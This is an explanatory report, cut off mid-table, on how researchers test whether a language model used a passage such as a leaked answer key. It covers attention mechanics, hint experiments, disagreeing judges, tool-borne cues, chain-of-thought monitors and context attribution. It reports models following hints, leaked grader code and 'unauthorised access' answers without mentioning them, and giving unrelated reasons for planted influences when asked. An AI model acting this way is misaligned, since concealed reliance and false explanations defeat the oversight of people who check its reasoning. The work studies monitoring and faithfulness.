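# Attention and Information Flow as Evidence That a Language Model Used a Passage

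## What it means for a model to use a passage

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from everything before it: the question, any documents or notes that came with it, and the text the model has already written. Some of that material may be off limits, such as a leaked answer key or a document that the operator has told the model to ignore. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but it can leave out any use of forbidden material. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for signs that a particular passage played a part. Routing evidence is evidence about how information moves between positions in the text. It includes the attention weights a model computes as it runs and the results of experiments that block or replace its internal signals. The standard comparison, which is simpler, is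 to run the model again without the passage and see whether the answer changes.

In a hypothetical case, a model receives a question with four options, A to D. The prompt also contains a line of metadata, which test software might have left behind, giving the answer as C. The model writes a few paragraphs of reasoning that never mention the metadata, then answers C. Over many runs, the probability of C is 0.85 with the metadata and 0.20 without it.

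Anyone who knows both numbers can tell that the metadata mattered, but someone who has only the first run sees a plausible argument and an answer that agrees with the metadata. They might reasonably ask whether the model "used" the metadata. "Used" can mean several different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works.

### How information moves inside the model

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96), and each layer adds its output to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer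 adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part, the only part that carries information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without attention can only predict the next token from the current one. So for the metadata to affect an answer 300 tokens later, attention has to carry information from the metadata's position to later ones.

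The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ in a form that comes to this:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(X_{\le i} W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

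Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ at the layer's input, and $X_{\le i}$ stacks these vectors for all positions up to $i$. The four $W$ matrices are fixed after training, and $d_h$ is the head's dimension.

The right-hand formula determines where the head attends. At position $i$, the head computes a query from that position and a key from every position up to and including $i$, then scores how well the query matches each key. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If $a_{ij}$ is 0.30, then 30% of the head's attention at position $i$ goes to position $j$. The left-hand formula determines what the head copies. $W_V$ extracts a value from each position, $W_O$ converts it into the form the head writes to the residual stream at position $i$, and the attention weights set how much each position contributes.

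Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. A plot of attention weights shows only where the head attends. What it copies is much harder to interpret, and Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls this the opaque half of attention. In Oskin's example, a conventional 125-million-parameter model continued "it was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", but "worst" ranked below 44,000th when Oskin translated the attention heads' outputs into vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues found copying easier to interpret in a one-layer toy model, where 10 of 12 heads appeared to simply copy, raising the probability of whatever token they attended to.

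The separation holds within a single head, but not across layers, because the information an early head copies can change a later head's queries and keys. In the invented case, the metadata might cause a later head to attend to option C in the question. That head would then copy from the question and put no attention weight on the metadata, even though the metadata had determined where it attended.

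### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model used the metadata" could mean any of these:

1. The model read the passage. At some later position, some head gave it a substantial attention weight.
2. The passage's content reached the answer position. Where the model is about to write its answer, the residual stream carries information about what the passage says.
3. The passage changed the answer. Without it, the model would have answered differently.
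4. The model said so. Its written reasoning verbalises the use of the passage.

The claim about reading needs the word "substantial" because a softmax gives every position a share of attention above zero, so an ordinary head reads everything before it in a literal sense. The researcher chooses the threshold for what counts as substantial.

A head can attend strongly to a token without copying much information from it. Suppose a head gives the letter C in the metadata a weight of 0.60, but the vector it copies from there has a length of only 0.1, so the contribution has length 0.06. The same head gives a word in the question a weight of 0.05 and copies a vector of length 8, which contributes 0.40. The word has nearly seven times the letter's effect on the head's output, even though it gets a twelfth of the attention. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone do not account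 for the size of the vectors they multiply. A large vector may also carry the wrong information, such as that a tag is present but not which letter is inside it.

Low attention weight can also be misleading. The answer position may give the metadata almost no weight and still receive its content, because a token in between (a relay token) attends to the metadata and the answer position attends to that token.

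Content from a passage can also reach a model's internal state without having any effect. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open-weight models multiple-choice questions with planted hints. Each question appeared once with each option hinted, so the hinted letter could not be inferred from the question alone. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to recover that letter from the residual stream at the end of the chain of thought, using only chains that did not mention the hint according to a keyword filter. For Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the probe was right more than 86% of the time in every setting, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing. It was less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, but still well above chance.

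Such a result is weak evidence when the model is about to give the hinted answer, because the probe may only be detecting that answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin also found high accuracy in the more informative cases, where the final answer did not follow the hint. Information that the metadata favours C can therefore be present at the answer position even when the model goes on to answer A. But a probe can also extract information that the later layers never use, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on have any causal role.

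When something in the text changes a model's answer, the model's explanation may not mention it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

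What the model says about a passage can go with any combination of the other three claims. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, describes a case close to the invented one. The question was what GDP stands for, and a metadata tag marked a wrong option, B, as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered A, correctly, without mentioning the tag. Asked afterwards, it replied that it had noticed the tag and disregarded it. Here silence went with an answer that did not follow the tag at all. (The reply is not proof that the model read the tag the first time, because the follow-up question gave it another chance to.)

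Models also sometimes report using information that they did not use. Matton and colleagues found that some explanations of answers to medical questions made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. Mehta told models to look for hints, gave them questions that contained none, and counted 68.2% of 220 responses as reporting one. That figure may be too high, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and would also have counted a response such as "I notice no hints here".

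It is also hard to decide what counts as a model saying that it used a passage. Under the judging instructions in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), a response counts only if it makes clear that the metadata led the model to its choice. A response that mentions the metadata and then picks another option does not count. Results also depend on the judge. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic classifiers put the overall rate of faithful reasoning at 69.7% and 82.6%.

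### Reliance defined by a pair of runs

Of the four claims, the one about changing the answer is what people usually care about when they suspect a model of using a leaked answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give it a precise form, which they use to score detectors that see only the run with the hint. They run the model on two prompts that differ only in whether the hint is there, and pick the most probable token at each step so that each prompt has one definite answer. Writing $\hat{y}_1$ for the answer with the hint and $\hat{y}_0$ for the answer without it,

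$$Y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat{y}_1 \ne \hat{y}_0 \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}}, \qquad Y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The model relies on the hint, in other words, if adding the hint changes the answer and changes it to the hinted one.

An answer that matches a hint doesn't show that the model used the hint, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin call such answers aligned, and call answers that switched to the hinted option motivated. The two can't be told apart from the output of a single run. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) draw a related distinction between a source that influences a statement and one that merely supports it. For example, metadata that gives the answer as C supports the answer C regardless of how the model arrived at it.

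The results of Ferreira and colleagues suggest how much a count of matches can overstate a model's use of a hint, since the count includes answers the model could have reached without it. Their hints always contained the correct answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, their base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave the hinted answer 45.9% of the time with the hint and 37.2% of the time without it.

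When a planted hint is wrong, a model's answer matching it is fairly good evidence that the model relied on the hint. Ferreira and colleagues report that two of their models happened to give a randomly chosen wrong answer less than 1% of the time in mathematics and less than 10% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Mehta, who planted only wrong answers, treats a match as evidence of reliance. Some of those matches were presumably ordinary mistakes, because in 18.6% of Mehta's trials the models chose a wrong option that the hint had not named. A real leaked answer key is usually correct, and matching a correct answer is the weakest evidence of reliance because the model may have reached that answer on its own.

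The requirement that the answer move towards the hint also matters, because a hint can change a model's answers without the model following it. One model that Ferreira and colleagues tested, CODI, reasons in internal vectors rather than words. Before any further training, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when they added a sentence containing the correct answer.

Ferreira and colleagues call the difference between the two match rates the total effect. In the invented case, it is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. It equals the rate of switches towards the hinted answer minus the rate of switches away from it, so a total effect near zero could hide many individual switches that cancel out.

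It also leaves some doubt about any single run. Suppose we run the model 100 times with the metadata and 100 times without it, pairing the runs so that both in a pair use the same random draws. C is the answer in 85 of the runs with the metadata and 20 of the runs without it. At most 20 of the 85 would have ended in C anyway, so the metadata made the difference in at least 65. Only 15 runs with the metadata didn't end in C, so at least 5 of the 20 runs that ended in C without it also did so with it, and the metadata made the difference in at most 80. The two probabilities alone therefore show only that, for a given run with the metadata that answered C, the chance that the metadata was responsible is between 76% and 94%.

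A yes-or-no definition misses some influence. If metadata raised the probability of C from 0.55 to 0.99, C would be the most probable answer both times, and the paired runs would normally show no reliance. Matton and colleagues measure how far the whole distribution of answers shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without the change. This measure detects such a rise, but it also gives a positive score when a passage makes the answer it recommends less likely.

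### What access each test requires

| Test | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Read the chain of thought for a mention of the passage | The written reasoning |
| Remove the passage and compare answers over repeated runs | Text, and control of the prompt |
| Remove the passage and compare the probability of one answer | Token probabilities |
| Read attention weights or probe the residual stream | Weights and activations (the internal values of a run) |
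| Block attention or replace internal signals | Weights, and the ability to change activations during a run |

The paired comparison needs only sampled text, and Matton and colleagues designed their method for models whose interface returns nothing else. For an effect as large as the one in the invented example, 20 runs of each prompt would leave little doubt, but separating a rate of 0.20 from one of 0.25 by two standard errors takes more than 500 runs of each.

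The tester can avoid many of those runs by using token probabilities. But once the model has written its reasoning, the probability of C depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning supports C, the probability may be close to 1 whatever the prompt contained, so the tester still has to average over many chains of thought to recover figures like 0.85 and 0.20.

Companies do not always provide these probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message for GPT-5 models stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the newer models also provide token probabilities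 only at that setting, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would not provide them.

Attention weights exist only inside the computation. Even people who have a model's weights may have to do extra work to see them, because FlashAttention, a common fast implementation, never stores the full table of attention weights. This obstacle is minor for anyone with the model's weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed the attention weights they needed for Llama-3.1-8B in less than half the time of one ordinary pass through the model. Outsiders cannot read, block or patch the attention of a closed model. They can run such experiments on open-weight models, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Mirtaheri and Belkin did with models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, but only the developer of a much larger closed model can check whether it routes a leaked answer in the same way.

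## Hint experiments and what models say about them

Comparing answers with and without a passage requires only text, so researchers can do it with closed models and over thousands of questions. They have usually also read the chain of thought to find out how often it mentions a passage the model relied on. These experiments don't involve examining the model's internals, but they are relevant to routing evidence because they measure how often the written reasoning gives no sign that the model used the passage, and because they supply labelled cases for testing other methods.

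The standard design has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the runs in which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Give the reasoning from those runs to a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether the reasoning names the hint and depends on it.

The disclosure rate is the share of kept runs that pass the last step. Researchers usually call the remaining runs unfaithful, although *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

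Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always came first. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the first option. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the reordering, and that when the first option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Neither model was a reasoning model, trained to reason at length before answering. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

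### How often models disclose a hint

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the design to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They took questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a harder set in graduate-level science, and used six types of hint:

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user, or a Stanford professor, favours an option |
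| Consistency | An earlier reply, scripted by the experimenters, in which the model chose that option |
| Visual marker | A black square beside the right answer in the worked examples and beside the hinted option in the question |
| Metadata | A block of tags that lists the answer |
| Leaked grader code | A checking function that returns "true" only for the hinted letter |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has broken into the system, with the answer and a remark that using it is optional |

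A model can also change its answer between two runs by chance, and then it has no use of the hint to disclose. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by looking at switches to options that nobody had hinted. Let $p$ be the rate of switches to the hinted option and $q$ the rate of switches to the others. With four options, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If chance switches fall evenly, a rate of $q/2$ lands on the hinted option by luck, and the corrected disclosure rate is

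$$D_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{D_{\text{raw}}}{1 - q/(2p)}$$

with a ceiling of 100%. Suppose 30% of answers switch to the hinted option and 6% switch to one of the other two. About 3 of every 30 switches to the hint are then luck, and a raw disclosure rate of 22.5% becomes 25%.

Anthropic, which carried out the work, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Extra training on hard mathematics and coding problems raised Claude's disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

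In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model during training for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Random changes of answer can't explain much of that result, because the model chose the hinted wrong answer almost every time.

A replication in July 2026 ran the six hints on thirty models (ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight). By then Anthropic no longer considered the test informative for its newer models, saying that they used the hints much less, and in some settings hardly ever. The replication found that all thirty models still followed hints, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones, particularly when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong opinion, but it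 followed the visual marker to a wrong option on 24% of eligible questions. Wrong grader code influenced it more than any other wrong hint.

The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned doing so. This low rate of mentions is hard to compare with older figures because the GPT and Gemini models, like the newest Claude models, show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning. The summary could have left out a mention that was in the full text.

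In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and disclosed them more often. Two hosting companies' copies of the model gave matching results, so the replication probably did not use a faulty copy. Part of the difference in disclosure seems to come from the judge. Claude Opus 4.8, the replication's main judge, found much more disclosure than Claude 3 Opus did in the same transcripts, and Claude 3 Opus's figure was close to the original one. The difference in how often the model followed hints remains unexplained.

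### Why correct hints are hard to score

All thirty models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. A real leaked answer is usually correct, so this gap could be the most important number in the replication, though it is also one of the hardest to interpret.

A model can only switch to the correct answer on a question it first got wrong. But it may get such a question right on a second attempt without any help. To measure how often this happens, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second run had included a correct hint, all 16 would have looked like switches towards it. The standard scoring would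 have counted any reasoning that didn't mention the hint as unfaithful, even though that reasoning could have been accurate.

The correction for chance switches doesn't solve this, because a model doesn't choose evenly among the options on a second attempt. Suppose a model missed 100 questions and would get 15 of them right on a second attempt without a hint. With a correct hint, it gets 40 right and moves to a different wrong option on 6. It discloses the hint in its reasoning in 20 of the 40 correct runs. Chen and colleagues' correction would attribute only 3 of the 40 to luck, giving a disclosure rate of 20/37, or 54%. Subtracting the 15 instead gives 20/25, or 80%.

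The July 2026 replication dealt with the problem by running each missed question five times in total without a hint and dropping every question that the model got right even once, which removed about 41% of them. The median gap between wrong and correct hints fell from 34 points to 19, but the gap stayed positive for all thirty models. Some accidental successes must remain, since a model that solves a question one time in ten will, more often than not, miss it five times in a row. The samples were also small, because most of the models had missed only 14 to 63 of the MMLU questions.

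Disclosure is also harder to judge when the hint is correct, because a model can work out a sound solution and cite the hint only as confirmation. On a question about contract law, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through the relevant rule, reached option B, and noted that the metadata also gave B. As judges, Claude 3 Opus counted this as disclosed use of the hint, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument would have led to B anyway. When the replication counted any mention of the hint as disclosure, the gap was about 21 points rather than 34.

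Some researchers avoid the difficulty by planting only wrong answers. *CRoS* (2026) gives wrong hints on questions that the model first answered correctly, and makes the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. METR kept correct hints but switched to math problems with integer answers, and used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. Both designs make it much easier to establish that the model relied on the hint, but they leave out the common case in which a leaked answer is correct and the model had some chance of finding it. If the remaining 19-point gap is real, disclosure rates measured with wrong hints overstate how often models disclose that they used a leaked answer key.

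### Judges that disagree

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* extended the design to 12 open-weight reasoning models and used only wrong hints. Across 498 questions, Young collected 10,276 runs in which the model switched its answer to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the models disclosed the hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted them. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, but Young used more explicit hints and gave the judge different instructions.

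In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same runs in three ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models for cases where the search found nothing. The third used the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, which decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
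|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Leaked grading key | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods give roughly similar results for the grading key but very different results for sycophancy. For sycophancy hints, the search and panel together passed 883 runs that Claude Sonnet 4 failed, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed two that the search and panel failed. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the methods differed on whether the reasoning treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by search and panel, and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4.

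Young had no hand-labelled cases to show which method was right, and the best choice depends on the purpose. A bare mention is enough to alert someone checking whether a forbidden document played any part. Checking whether the explanation is faithful requires the stricter test, because a chain may include a mention of the professor but give a false, independent reason for a switch that the professor caused.

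Even under a strict test, graders can disagree about whether a model disclosed a hint. One question in the July 2026 replication concerned an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin, and leaked grader code pointed to a wrong option, appointing a legal guardian. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 returned several times to respecting the refusal, noted which option the code indicated, wrote that it should not rely on the code, and finally chose to respect the refusal. Its reply then argued for the guardian. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because the reasoning had cited the code, while Claude 3 Opus disagreed because the reasoning had argued against using it.

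Chance switches may also lower some of Young's figures, because *Lie to Me* does not correct for them. A sixth hint, left out of the table, only moved the target option to first place, and it produced 186 switches across all the models. If 186 of the 650 consistency switches were also accidental, with no mention of the hint, the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 50% rather than 35.5%.

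Readers are also more likely to find an acknowledgement of the hint in the reasoning trace than in the final answer. Using a rough keyword search, *Lie to Me* found one in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Cues that arrive through tools

In all these experiments, the hint is in the conversation itself. A model working as an agent is more likely to find a leaked answer or a forbidden document in a file, search result or email that it opens with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters how the hint reaches the model. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, has 5,100 samples and covers 15 open-weight models.

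The cues in FACE-Eval reveal a user's leanings rather than an answer. In one scenario, the model gives its view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue shows that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either at the end of the user's message or in the result of a tool call that the experimenters wrote into the conversation beforehand. The wording is the same in both places. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer that preference. A judge decides whether the answer takes the user's side and whether the reasoning mentions a decision to tailor it.

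Among answers that took the user's side, all 15 models recorded that decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models also recorded the decision less often with raw material than with a plain summary. Gema and colleagues measured silent adoption, the share of all cued answers that took the user's side without recording that decision. It was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tools on every model. A second judge from another company reproduced the main pattern, though the absolute rates changed.

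Taking the user's side is weaker evidence of reliance than switching to a hinted answer. Each scenario appears once with each of two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always leaned the same way would match the cue half the time. The models' answers matched it 43% to 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of coincidental matches by keeping only cases in which the model had been noncommittal without the cue, but some probably remain. Coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches where the cue had less effect, and the match rate was lowest for raw material that came through a tool. Part of the difference between tools and user messages could therefore come from matches that involved no tailoring.

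Gema and colleagues also tested whether a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, could identify which answers had followed a preference. They measured how often it scored a random answer that had followed one higher than a random answer that had not, so guessing would give 0.5. The monitor reached 0.71 to 0.73. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved slightly when given the reasoning in both cases.

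Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the difference in silent adoption between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen models, the difference narrowed mostly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message increased.

### Asking the model afterwards

If the reasoning doesn't mention a passage, an investigator can ask the model what influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works when the cause is known. Its method, Thought Injection, plants the influence in the model's own chain of thought rather than in the prompt.

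The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with an item that models almost always include. They planted a sentence at the start of the reasoning that told the model to leave that item out. In the "extreme" version, the stated reason was hatred of humans. In the "plausible" version, it was milder, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. The planted sentence reduced the share of lists that included the expected item from more than 99% for all three models to between 7% and 44%.

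Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing from the list. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own reason.

| Model | Disclosure, extreme reason | Disclosure, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise the models mostly gave respectable reasons unrelated to the planted one, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. DeepSeek-R1's low disclosure rate may be partly an artefact, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question in every run with a planted sentence, including the 26% (extreme) and 44% (plausible) in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item and there was no omission to explain. This can't fully explain the low rate in the extreme condition, though. Even if every disclosure came from a run that had dropped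 the item, the rate among those runs would be only about 7%.

A truthful answer was possible in some runs, because one disclosure describes the planted instruction in detail. A model's later denial is therefore poor evidence that a passage did not affect its answer. The difference between the two columns also suggests that denials are least reliable when the real reason would look worst.

### When the model has to reason in writing

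The hints in the standard design are easy to use. A model can take the letter C from a line of metadata in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. METR tested what happens when clues are harder to use. Its 131 clues ranged from a stated answer to puzzles, such as a software log that gives the answer as the length of a string plus 4,002. To measure difficulty, METR asked each model to solve each clue without writing any reasoning and recorded how often it succeeded. If a model succeeded at most 1% of the time, METR classified the clue as requiring written reasoning.

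METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of that kind and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem itself. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments, because a model passes if its reasoning works through the clue's arithmetic, even if it never mentions where the numbers came from. When METR required an explicit mention, the models were not reliable even on complex clues. The prompt also strongly steered the models towards the clues, because without that steering Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

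METR also built a detector that was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well on clues that were easy to read, including those the model never mentioned. However, the model couldn't solve the problems in the clue runs on its own, so it had to give correct answers without a working derivation. METR notes that the other runs used easier problems, and that the detector could have been responding to this difference in difficulty. A model that uses a leaked answer to a question it can nearly solve might write a much more convincing derivation.

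In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that models can fail to mention information that influenced their answers, even in a setting where METR's result might seem to rule this out. They gave language models hard classification tasks, including diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought for many of the comparisons. To make sure the written reasoning was necessary, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it.

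Their measure of influence is the same lower limit that came to 76% in the metadata example. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the correct answer with and without the fact, the fact influenced at least $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the correct answers, assuming that adding it doesn't make the model more likely to answer correctly without using it. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact, where restating a fact in a list of the patient's details did not count as using it.

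The two results are compatible because the models needed written steps for different things. In METR's hardest cases, the model needed them to work out the clue itself. In the diagnosis task, the model needed them to reach an answer, but it could use the patient's sex without spending any steps on it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a fact can slightly influence many steps, and they expect models to stop leaving it unmentioned only when they must spend a long run of steps mainly on that fact. A model can use a leaked answer letter without such a run, however hard the question is. METR's near-perfect record is therefore weak evidence about leaked answers, and METR found that the standard metadata, grader-code and sycophancy clues were trivial for every model it tested.

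The comparison has limits. A patient's sex is a legitimate part of a diagnosis, so a model has less reason to mention it than to mention a leaked answer, and the largest model that Bürger and colleagues tested had 31 billion parameters. Their figures also describe sets of responses. If at least 24% of correct diagnoses depended on the thyroxine note and almost none of the reasoning used it, then some responses must have omitted a note that affected the diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. Bürger and colleagues leave that task to future work on methods that examine the model's internals.

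## Removing or replacing parts of the context

Bürger and colleagues removed one fact at a time from a patient's record. This procedure, called leave-one-out, also works for a prompt that contains a leaked answer among search results, notes and emails. An investigator records the model's response, deletes one passage, and measures how much less probable the same response becomes.

Let $S$ be the full set of passages and $R$ the recorded response, and let $v(T)$ be the probability that the model gives $R$ when the prompt contains the question and only the passages in $T$. The leave-one-out score of passage $i$ is

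$$\text{LOO}_i = v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})$$

With $n$ passages this takes $n+1$ runs, one with the full context and one for each deletion. Each run can be a single forward pass, because the investigator supplies the recorded response and reads the probability of each token.

The probability of a long response is the product of its tokens' probabilities and soon becomes minute, so researchers often compare logarithms instead. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, measure the effect of removing a set of passages $T$ as the drop in log-probability:

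$$\text{drop}(T) = \log p(R \mid S) - \log p(R \mid S \setminus T)$$

In the metadata example, where the probability of C falls from 0.85 to 0.20, the natural log of the probability drops by 1.45. A fall from 0.020 to 0.005 gives almost the same drop, 1.39, although the model would hardly ever have given that answer before or after the change. For a single answer letter, the difference in probability is easier to interpret.

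When the model reasons before it answers, $R$ should be the answer alone. If $R$ included the reasoning, the score would mostly reflect how likely the model was to word its reasoning exactly that way. The investigator also has to average over newly sampled chains of thought, as in the simple paired comparison, but here for every deletion.

### Random deletions and Shapley values

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, deletes many passages at once. It treats each sentence as a passage and builds a set of prompts in which every sentence has an even chance of staying. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds of the recorded response:

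$$\log\frac{v(T)}{1-v(T)} \approx b + \sum_{i \in T} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, which is reasonable because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depended on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99.

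Across three benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and the other baselines at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. A simple sum of attention weights did nearly as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. In a test similar to searching for a leaked answer, the researchers hid instructions in the context that changed the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* later introduced a method that trains attention scores to predict such ablation results without the extra runs.

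Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the passages to the prompt one by one in a random order and noting how much each raises the probability of $R$ when it arrives. The Shapley value of a passage is its average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

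The values add up to the total effect of all the passages, and a passage that never changes the probability gets zero. Calculating them exactly takes one run for every subset of the passages, so $n$ passages need $2^n$ runs. That is 1,024 runs for 10 passages and more than a million for 20.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared these methods on 100 questions with ten documents each. For each question, they tested every pair of documents to find the pair whose removal made the response least likely. The last column below gives the share of the documents in these pairs that each method ranked in its top two, for Mistral-7B.

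| Method | Runs for $n$ passages | Runs for 10 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 11 | 0.57 |
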